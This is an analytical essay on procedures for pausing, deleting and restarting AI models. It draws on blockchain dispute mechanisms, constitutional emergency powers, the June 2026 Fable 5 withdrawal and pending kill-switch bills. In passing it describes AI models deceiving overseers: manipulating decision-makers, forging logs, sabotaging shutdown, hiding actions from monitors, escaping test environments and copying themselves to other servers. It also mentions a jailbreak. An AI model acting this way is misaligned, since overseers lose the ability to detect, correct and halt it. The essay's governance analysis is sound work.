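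It would be unwise to let only the developer challenge a permanent halt. A company facing lawsuits over a model's behaviour might welcome a halt that destroyed the evidence, and people the model had harmed would then need a way to object. The blockchain network Arbitrum used to accept challenges only from approved participants but now accepts them from anyone. For AI, anyone could submit evidence, but the authority would extend the challenge period only for evidence that might change its decision.

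A challenge process open to everyone may still attract no challengers. In a simulation of disputes over the side effects of AI agents' actions, *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) found that losses were about five times higher when people inflated their claims and no challenger appeared. Arbitrum acknowledges a similar problem, the verifier's dilemma, in which everyone expects someone else to check. An AI authority should therefore pay an independent examiner to look for mistakes in every deletion order, even if nobody complains.

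The challenge should also be simple to file, and one short filing should be enough to stop the deletion while the dispute continues. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who pays to keep a challenger's messages out of Ethereum. If there are T chances to send a message and the challenger needs to succeed N times, the attacker in the simplest model needs (T − N + 1)/N times the challenger's budget. A seven-day window has 50,400 chances, one for each 12-second block. The attacker would therefore need 50,400 times the challenger's budget to block a single message, but only about 1,400 times if the challenger had to send 35, roughly the number each side needs in some rollup disputes. A developer or authority that controls the logs can obstruct an AI challenger for far less money by delaying each request for access.

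### What evidence to keep

The authority should keep the weights and everything needed to run the model as it ran before the halt, including its instructions, software and any database it used. It should also keep the original alarm, the logs of what the model did, and a record of everyone who had access to them. A third party should hold a copy of these records, since the developer or the authority might want to alter them.

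Challengers also need to know why the order was made. A company facing deletion of its model on grounds as vague as those the US government gave Anthropic in June 2026 would struggle to show that the order was mistaken. If some evidence, such as instructions for a cyberattack, is too dangerous to publish, the authority can show it to examiners bound to secrecy and give the public a summary.

### Whether to question the model

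Investigators can run an isolated copy of the paused model and ask it about the incident. Its answers deserve some attention, but a model's claim that it is safe is very weak evidence.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model would deny being dangerous 99% of the time and a dangerous one 95% of the time. A denial would lower the chance of danger only to 89.6%. A confession would raise it to 97.8%, because a safe model would rarely confess. These numbers are invented, and the developer's training could easily change both denial rates.

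The model is more useful as a source of leads. If it says it deleted files because a user told it to, investigators can look for the instructions. What they find counts as much as if a person had told them where to look. The people questioning the model should pass on only what they can check, and those deciding whether to make the halt permanent should not talk to it, since a manipulative model might win them over.

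If the model had interests, fairness might require letting it object. An independent advocate could argue for preserving it, which would be safer than letting the model address the decision-makers directly.

### The burden of proof and missed deadlines

In an optimistic rollup, a claim becomes final unless a challenger proves it wrong. This works because most claims are correct and a challenger can prove an error conclusively. Whoever wants to delete a model should instead bear the burden of proof, because the loss is permanent and a model's safety is hard to prove.

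Under the earlier illustrative thresholds, if a pause prevents 90% of the possible harm, someone challenging a permanent halt needs only to bring the chance of danger below 50%, while someone who wants to restart the model has to bring it below about 0.1%. Between those figures, neither a permanent halt nor a restart is justified, so the model stays paused. This range narrows as the pause goes on, so the authority has to review the case regularly.

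If a deadline passes without an objection, that is evidence that the order was correct only if people were looking for mistakes. In the example, 15.5 days of looking without finding a mistake would reduce the chance that the order was mistaken from 10% to about 0.5%. If the notice went to an abandoned email address, the chance would still be 10%. Before an unchallenged deletion goes ahead, the independent examiner should confirm that notices reached the main users and that someone completed the planned tests.

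Sometimes a challenger files in time but the reviewers do not decide by the deadline. Deleting the model automatically would then let an authority win by delaying, while restarting it automatically would let the developer do the same. The least harmful default is to leave the model sealed and set a new decision date, although this still rewards delay by a developer who mainly wants to stop the deletion.

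An authority also needs some power to shorten the challenge period if the weights' storage becomes unsafe. It should first have to show why it cannot move the weights somewhere safer. Otherwise, it could use any security scare to avoid a challenge.

### Challenges made only for delay

A developer may file a challenge it knows is hopeless, because each extra week keeps the model in existence, and a new government or a change in public opinion might save it.

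Rollups discourage such delays with bonds, deposits that people lose if they make a false claim. Arbitrum recommends a bond of 3,600 ether for anyone who posts a claim about the rollup's transactions, an amount based on the harm from delay. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion in the system, and at 5% annual interest, delaying all of it by an extra week would cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum concluded that the bond should be worth more than $3.7 million. Honest participants get their bonds back, and people who cannot afford one can pool their money.

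A bond priced this way would be less effective against an AI developer. In the illustrative case, a week's delay adds 0.63 units of expected loss. A developer with a 1% chance of saving a model worth 100 units would gain 1 unit on average by challenging, so it would risk a bond of 0.63 units even if it knew the model was dangerous. A much larger bond might deter the developer, but it would certainly exclude a patients' group or a university researcher. The rules could require a bond only from those who profit from the model, and take it only if the challenge was made in bad faith. The money should not go to the authority that ordered the deletion. *Hollow Victory* (2025) describes rollups in which a losing challenger's deposit goes to the person whose claim was challenged. Under the same rule, an authority would have a financial reason to defend bad orders.

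Limits on time may work better than bonds. Arbitrum allows seven days to start a dispute and seven more to resolve it, so a last-minute challenge can delay the result to at most 14 days, provided that honest participants can afford to respond. Many rollups also give each side its own clock, as in competitive chess, that runs only when that side has to act. If the developer of a suspect model took six days to hand over its logs, those days would count against the developer's time, not the examiner's. An authority could also require challengers to raise all their objections together, and allow another round only for evidence that did not exist before.

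### The price of MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

People can also abuse the power to order a halt. MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum since renamed Sky, tried to prevent this by making its shutdown very expensive to trigger. Holders of its voting token, MKR, could shut the system down, with no challenge period, by depositing enough tokens in the Emergency Shutdown Module. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* explains that depositors lost their tokens permanently, even if the deposits never reached the required total. Other holders could see the deposits arriving and disable the module first, so depositors might lose their tokens without causing a shutdown.

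By June 2022, triggering MakerDAO's emergency shutdown required a deposit of 150,000 MKR, worth $225 million. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* checks whether anyone could profit from doing so. An attacker could borrow 110,000 MKR, sell them at $1,500 each, shut the system down and buy them back at perhaps $75 each. That would make about $157 million, which is $68 million less than the deposit. A hostile government, however, might not mind the loss. The shutdown was also not necessarily permanent, because MakerDAO's users could start the system again.

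The price was a bigger obstacle for honest people, because a holder who discovered a serious flaw would do better to sell their tokens than to sacrifice them to shut the system down. The module might therefore have gone unused in a real emergency. The analysis suggested that MakerDAO consider disabling it, and an upgrade disabled it in May 2025. ChainSecurity's *Sky ChiefMigration Audit* covered the code for that upgrade but not its economic effects.

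Charging a lot to trigger the initial pause of an AI system would be a mistake, because the first person to notice the danger may be an employee with little money. Someone who raises a false alarm in good faith should lose nothing.

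## Who may halt, delete and restart

MakerDAO had to make its emergency shutdown expensive because a few people could use it to stop everything. A power to halt AI can be easy to use if it stops less. Mistakenly pausing, deleting or restarting a model does very different amounts of harm, so each decision should have its own decision-makers, and more of them should have to agree when a mistake would be worse.

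### Five key-holders

Suppose five bodies each hold a key to a model: its developer, a safety regulator, the company that owns the data centre, an independent testing laboratory and a partner government. Each wrongly agrees to act against a safe model 2% of the time and wrongly refuses to act against a dangerous one 10% of the time. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent.

If any one of the five can pause the model, a safe model keeps running only if all five judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of a false pause. A dangerous model escapes a pause only if all five wrongly refuse, and the chance of that is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. For a rule that needs k votes, the chance of action is the sum of C(5, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(5 − j) for every j from k to 5, where q is the chance that each one votes to act, which is 2% for a safe model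 and 90% for a dangerous one.

| Votes needed | Action against a safe model | No action against a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.0078% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

If four key-holders must agree to delete a model, false deletions fall below one in a million, but the key-holders miss 8.1% of needed deletions. This miss rate is high, but a model that is not deleted stays paused, and the key-holders can vote again.

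The case for letting one key-holder pause a model is less obvious because it depends on how often key-holders can be reached. In the earlier example, an alarm means a 9.0% chance of danger, a false pause loses 1 unit and a pause prevents 900 of 1,000 units of harm. If every key-holder can be reached, the expected loss from mistakes is 0.09 units under a one-vote rule and 0.04 under a two-vote rule. If each key-holder is unreachable 10% of the time, the expected loss is 0.10 units with one vote and 0.45 with two. Unreachable key-holders also raise missed deletions under the four-vote rule from 8.1% to 24%, but this matters less because deletion is rarely urgent.

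Wrongly agreeing to a restart is more dangerous than wrongly refusing one. If each of five key-holders independently agrees to restart a dangerous model 2% of the time and refuses to restart a safe one 10% of the time, and a restart needs three votes, about one in 13,000 dangerous models will be restarted and 0.86% of safe ones will stay off.

The developer should be able to pause its own model but should not vote on whether to delete or restart it. The developer may want to restart a profitable model too soon, or to delete a model that is evidence against it. A representative of the model's users could vote in its place.

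### Evidence that misleads everyone

Five key-holders who read the same report do not make independent mistakes. Suppose that in 2% of cases involving a safe model, all five see the same misleading log and each has a 50% chance of believing it, while their other mistakes become rarer, so that each still wrongly votes to delete 2% of the time overall. Under the four-vote rule, false deletions rise from less than one in a million, the rate if their mistakes were independent, to about one in 270.

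Key-holders who rely on the same logs can also all miss a needed pause. If 1% of dangerous systems can forge logs that fool everyone, the chance of a missed pause rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. Adding five more key-holders would hardly help if they read the same forged logs. Giving the existing ones different evidence would help more. For example, the data-centre company could measure hardware activity while the laboratory tests the model itself.

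Shared evidence also affects whether deletion should need three votes or four. If a pause prevents 99% of the harm, four votes are better as long as fewer than about 46% of the models proposed for deletion are dangerous. If a pause prevents only 90%, that threshold falls to about 8%, because each missed deletion then does ten times as much harm. The case for four votes therefore depends on storing paused models securely. Another reason to prefer four votes is that a missed deletion can be corrected later, while a mistaken one cannot.

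### Emergency powers in constitutions

Constitutional theorists have long studied how to give someone enough power to deal with an emergency and then take it back. Their oldest model is the Roman dictatorship. When the republic faced an invasion or a revolt, the senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who took command for at most six months. The people who decided there was an emergency therefore did not receive the power to deal with it.

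In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied Rome and several modern states and drew up conditions for using emergency powers safely. Whoever exercises the power should not decide when the emergency begins or ends. No emergency measure should be permanent in its character or effects, and afterwards the government should return as completely as possible to its earlier condition. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's *The Law of the Exception* (2004) similarly describes emergency powers as conservative, because their purpose is to restore the previous legal order, so their holder may not use them to change that order permanently.

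Rome also shows how the model fails. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC without the usual time limit and rewrote the constitution, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, worried that a legislature might keep renewing an emergency out of habit or fear. In *The Emergency Constitution*, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he proposed letting the president act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a smaller minority could end it each time.

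### Permanent acts during an emergency

The rule against permanent change, read literally, doesn't forbid deleting an AI model, because it protects laws and institutions. Governments have long taken irreversible actions in emergencies. Soldiers kill people, and firefighters have demolished houses to stop a fire from spreading. People don't generally consider these acts unconstitutional just because they are permanent.

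The reasons behind the rule apply to AI shutdown better than its wording does. People in an emergency act quickly, on poor information, and with fewer checks than usual, so their decisions should be as easy as possible for others to correct later. Deleting an AI system leaves less room for correction than the changes Rossiter feared, since a later legislature can at least repeal a bad law.

Restoring the previous order makes sense when the threat came from outside, such as an invading army. But if a model was dangerous, restoring the previous order would mean letting a company run it again, which nobody should want. This is an argument against restarting the model, but it doesn't require deleting it, because keeping it paused is enough.

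The theorists' worry that rulers will use an emergency to entrench themselves applies only in some cases, because a government would rarely gain power by deleting a company's model. It might if the model held evidence of the government's misconduct or if the company were a political opponent.

Emergency powers over AI should therefore allow only pausing and sealing, and deletion should go through a slower procedure with a challenge period. The exception is when waiting would remove the chance to delete the model, as in the earlier example of attackers about to seize the only building that holds a dangerous model. Even then, the person who ordered the pause should not be able to order the deletion alone.

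### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows what happens when one department holds nearly all of these powers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

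On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. If those companies were relying on Amazon's report, their calls added almost no further evidence.

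Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to respond. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said that the two sides had already talked for hours that morning. According to Digital Today's summary, Politico reported that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours. These accounts may describe different stages of the same dispute.

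The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check nationality, so everyone lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Other government agencies had not reviewed the order. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order did not need such a review.

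The department's legal authority was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a 2018 law about emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Rozenshtein still considered the legal authority plausible and thought the facts were less clear than the law.

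### The dispute over the evidence

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that applying the order's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models.

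Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

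These tests are good evidence that the reported technique added little danger, but Anthropic ran them and had a great deal to gain from the result. They also don't address all of the officials' concerns. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access without being threatened. Officials also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the jailbreak instead of fixing it or pausing access.

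The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. He thought the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, after which people should examine the evidence. This is a sensible argument for a short pause, since officials may have only hours to judge a technical report, but a poor one for a 19-day pause, because Anthropic and outside experts could have run the decisive comparison with other models early on.

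### What the restart depended on

Access to the models returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted named American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, and restoring it first makes sense only because its users were few and known to the government. Many of them defended critical infrastructure, and CEPA argues that the withdrawal had hurt such defenders.

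Anthropic says the classifier it trained during the halt blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at a Commerce Department testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, though some foreign users of Mythos 5 were still waiting for access.

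According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter linked the decision to three promises. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

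The restart depended on a technical fix, a set of promises and the goodwill of the department that had ordered the halt. No one had to show whether the models had been dangerous. Anthropic also did not know at the start what it would have to do. Three days after the order, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the answer might be an attitude change, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which is not a condition engineers can test.

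The Commerce Department declared the emergency, exercised the power and decided when to stop. By Rossiter's standards, one body should not have done all three. A court might have checked the department. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that it dropped the case once access returned. The models' return helped Legion but left the government's authority as unclear as before.

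A published standard would have helped both sides. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Companies that sell AI models should not make the final decisions about such a scale, but even an imperfect one would let an official state in advance which scores would justify a pause and which would end it.

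### Who should hold the pause

A developer can usually stop its model faster than anyone else and knows the most about how the model behaves, but it also loses revenue when it stops the model. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) points out that leaving the off switch with developers, as one American bill mostly would, entrusts the last safeguard to companies racing each other to build stronger models.

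In the earlier example, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds the activation threshold of 0.1%. Suppose the developer bears the whole 1-unit loss from a false pause but only 1% of the 1,000 units of harm, because strangers suffer the rest. Its own threshold is then 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%, so a rational developer would not pause when the chance of danger is between 0.1% and 9.1%, even though a pause would be justified. Fear of lawsuits or of losing its reputation would lower the developer's threshold, though probably not all the way to 0.1%.

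A government doesn't lose revenue from a shutdown, but it has other motives. Axios' sources attributed the June order partly to personal friction between Anthropic and the administration. Someone familiar with the matter expected companies to become afraid of offending the White House. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic, and TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated, but a company that has just fought the government in court will find that hard to believe, even if it is true.

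Critics also doubt that officials could use a shutdown power effectively. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a government switch was very unlikely to stop a cyberattack in time and far more likely to cause unexpected problems. He also expected companies to do only the legal minimum. The Hugging Face intrusion supports his point about speed, since the victim ended it on its own. But it doesn't show that a government power would be useless against a developer that knew about a danger and refused to act.

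If several bodies can each order a pause, one of them can act when the developer is reluctant to. This does little to prevent misuse, since a one-vote rule lets any key-holder order a pause for bad reasons. The best protection is to limit what one key-holder can do alone. A pause ordered by one key-holder could last three days, for example, and continue only if two others agreed. The same key-holder could not order another pause on the same evidence, and would have to give the developer that evidence when ordering the first, with secrecy rules if necessary. Under these rules, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12, but to extend the pause beyond June 15 it would have had to persuade somebody outside the Commerce Department.

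In a related proposal, Perez would require a working stop to be kept at every place where someone could halt an AI agent. He would also give public authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence. This right is essential because key-holders who can see only what the developer shows them are not really independent.

### Ending a pause that nobody reviews

A pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If an overworked authority has a 5% chance each month of reviewing a paused model, a safe model has a 54% chance of still being off a year later. Anthropic avoided this in June partly because the company was too important to ignore. Its staff had meetings at the Commerce Department, and officials scheduled others with the CIA and the president's science adviser. A small developer in the same position might have waited months for a reply.

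It is safer to keep a model paused and require votes on restarting it at fixed dates than to let the pause expire automatically. An expiry date is the simplest remedy, but a dangerous model may start running again because nobody renewed the pause in time. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency rule, because citizens get their rights back when it lapses.

Ackerman's rising majorities are still useful for AI pauses. If 60% of the five key-holders must agree to continue a pause, any three can end it by voting against it. Raising the requirement to 80% would let any two end it, so a restart would become easier as the pause goes on.

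With the illustrative error rates, and if key-holders make mistakes independently, a two-vote restart rule would let through 0.38% of dangerous models. If a model still has a 9.0% chance of being dangerous and could do 1,000 units of harm, that adds an expected loss of about 0.35 units, less than the 0.91 units lost on average by pausing it for two more weeks. Letting a single key-holder restart it would add 8.6 units, as much as pausing it for another 19 weeks. The requirement could therefore fall to two votes but not to one. If misleading evidence can fool several key-holders together, as in the earlier example, the two-vote rule lets through about 1.7% of dangerous models, and the authority should wait longer before reducing the requirement to two votes.

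Whoever orders a pause should also write down what would end it. The order should name the suspected danger, the tests that would show whether it is real, the person responsible for running them and the date of the first vote. If the key-holders miss that date, a court should take over the decision. A restart should begin with a few users whom the developer can monitor closely, so that another pause would cause less disruption if the key-holders turn out to be wrong.

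### Paying for false activations

A false pause can harm people who had nothing to do with the alarm. Legion said in its lawsuit that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. If the public benefits from a cautious pause, it seems unfair for a few companies to bear the losses. Ackerman argued on the same grounds that governments should compensate innocent people detained in an emergency.

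American courts have often been less generous with compensation. In *United States v. Caltex*, decided in 1952, the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for oil facilities in Manila that its army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A developer whose model the government deleted in an emergency might also go uncompensated unless a statute required payment.

One option is to let companies sue the regulator for needless halts. This would discourage frivolous orders, but it would also give the regulator the same incentive as the developer to delay a halt. If the regulator pays in full for needless halts but receives only a little blame for failing to order necessary ones, it will wait for much stronger evidence than it should.

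It would also be hard to decide which halts were false. A court might have taken years to settle whether the June order was justified.

Tying compensation to the length of the pause would avoid both difficulties. The first few days could be unpaid, leaving key-holders free to act on a weak suspicion. After that, developers and customers would receive a fixed daily rate until investigators found the model dangerous, and such a finding would not cancel payment for earlier days. This would give the regulator a reason to finish the investigation without discouraging it from starting one. A levy on all large developers, rather than the regulator's own budget, could fund the payments.

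The rate should cover only part of the losses, because a developer fully insured against pauses would have less reason to prevent the alarms. A developer that hid evidence or delayed the tests should get nothing for the days it wasted, but its customers should still get their share. Large customers could claim for the work of switching to another model. It would hardly be worth processing claims from the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, had access to Fable 5.

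Deletion would need a separate compensation rule, since a daily rate suits only a temporary halt. Independent valuers could estimate the model's worth before the key-holders vote, while they can still test it. The government would owe that amount if evidence later showed that the model had been safe. But deletion would destroy the best evidence, so the developer would struggle to prove its claim. Money also could not replace what researchers might have learned from the model.

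## What shutdown laws and bills say about preservation and restart

The US government used an export rule to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Congress had never passed a law for halting a running AI model. Members of Congress and California officials have since proposed several such laws. Most of these proposals would leave a halted model intact, so the halt could be reversed, but few explain how the model could return to service.

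### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, cut off particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would cover companies that sell access to a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps.

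The bill lists four possible actions, and deletion is not one of them. The Secretary could order other measures because the list is not exhaustive. But a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system has been running), so an emergency order to delete the weights would conflict with the bill. According to Perez, no other American proposal includes this preservation duty.

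The duty begins only when the Secretary issues an order, so a company could delete an embarrassing model during the 15 days it has to report an incident, unless a separate law against destroying evidence applied. The bill doesn't specify how long the company must keep the weights or how securely, and it doesn't require anyone else to hold a copy. It also doesn't mention the instructions, software and databases that investigators would need to run the system as it ran before the halt.

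A company that deleted the weights after an order could be fined up to $20 million per day of violation. That maximum daily fine is about two weeks' income from the model for a company that only just meets the revenue test. Because deletion can't be undone, it is unclear whether it would count as one day's violation or as a new violation every day afterwards. If it counted as one day, a company facing billions of dollars in lawsuits might choose to delete the evidence and pay the fine.

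According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would establish a graduated framework that runs from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. However, the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider such a framework when writing the rules. The possible measures include slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary need not try the milder measures first. The bill lists suspension and shutdown separately without defining either, so a company could not tell from the wording of an order whether officials expected the system to be restarted.

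### Forty-eight hours to object

A company that thinks an order is mistaken has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the halt stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does nothing, the petition fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The court has no deadline for its ruling.

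Keeping the halt in force is sensible, because any company can write a petition in two days and restarting a dangerous model could be disastrous. Treating silence as a refusal is also the safer default, but it lets the Secretary reject a good petition without reading it. A fixed date for another decision would solve this, but the bill doesn't set one.

The 48-hour limit on petitions suits a company that disputes the order from the start, but doesn't help one that accepts there was a problem and then fixes it. Anthropic did this in June, and under this bill its time to petition would have run out 17 days before Fable 5 returned. The appeals court might not help either, because judges reviewing an agency's order usually ask whether the evidence the agency had justified it, and a later repair doesn't change that evidence.

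Under the bill, only the company can petition. It must tell users about the order where practicable, but a hospital that relies on the model has no right to contest the halt, even though it may know better than the company how the halt is affecting patients.

### No expiry date and no restart test

The bill as introduced doesn't set an end date for an order or a standard a model must meet before restarting, and it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the danger is over. Once the company confirms that it has carried out the order, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The Secretary must also send Congress a report on the incident and the measures ordered.

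The conditions for issuing an order can't serve as a restart test because they concern past events. The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as the system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or doing something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. If a model hid its actions from a monitor in March, that will still be true in December, however thoroughly the developer has repaired it. If the condition were based on present risk, it could stop being met, and the company would then have grounds to ask for its model back.

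The Secretary could presumably lift an order anyway, because agencies can usually withdraw their own decisions. But the company would depend on the goodwill of the official who halted its model, as Anthropic did in June. A short amendment could fix this by having each order list what the company must show before a restart and by letting the company petition again whenever it has new evidence.

Congress can still amend the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

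### California's recommendations

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch. But in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, he asked state agencies how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he presented their answer on November 18.

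According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that state officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it, but the halt would apply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

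A duty to lift the order improves on the federal bill, but legislators would have to word it carefully. A model that is switched off poses little imminent danger, so read literally, the duty would require officials to lift a successful order almost as soon as it took effect. A better test is whether the danger would return if the model restarted. A statute should also name who decides this and require the developer to keep the weights and logs, which investigators will need.

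California's standard of "compelling" evidence is high for a halt that officials can undo. In the earlier illustration, a two-week pause was worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of danger, far below what most people would call compelling. CalMatters reports, however, that officials could use the power only when a company refused to contain its own system. This arrangement works if companies act on weak evidence, but they may not. The illustrative developer who bore only 1% of the possible harm would not pause voluntarily until the chance of danger reached 9.1%. If officials took "compelling" to mean a 75% chance of danger, nobody would have to halt a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous.

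A court that can suspend the shutdown order can protect a developer from a baseless halt, but it could also put a dangerous model back into service after a judge has spent only a few days on the technical evidence. An unsure judge could allow a limited restart, with a few closely monitored users, until the final ruling.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes shutdown plans that developers would draw up with their cloud-computing providers to stop training runs, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A complete shutdown would be a last resort. Models already running on outside servers are hard to disable, according to the report.

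None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress might limit what California can do. One federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

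### Stops in other laws and bills

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under this wording, the company could at least try to show that the risk had ended, which it could not do if the trigger were a past incident.

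The PAUSE Act, a failed California bill on companion chatbots, has the clearest rule for ending a halt because it specifies who can end it and what they must do first. If a user showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. But as Perez points out, the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator. Reading one conversation is also far easier than deciding whether a powerful model is safe.

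Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that halts them "in a safe state". The people who oversee the system for the company using it can press the button, but no public authority can. The act doesn't define a safe state. Perez argues that for an AI agent, this depends on which part someone stops and what they save at each step. Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions the agent has already sent to other programs, and cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. A useful definition would therefore require operators to save the logs before turning off the machines.

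Public authorities in the EU can also require a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can mean disabling the system for the businesses that use it. They can also give the company up to 15 working days to bring the system into compliance. None of these measures requires anyone to destroy the model. The option to comply implies that a repaired system may stay on the market, but the act contains no procedure for restarting a system that someone has stopped with the stop button.

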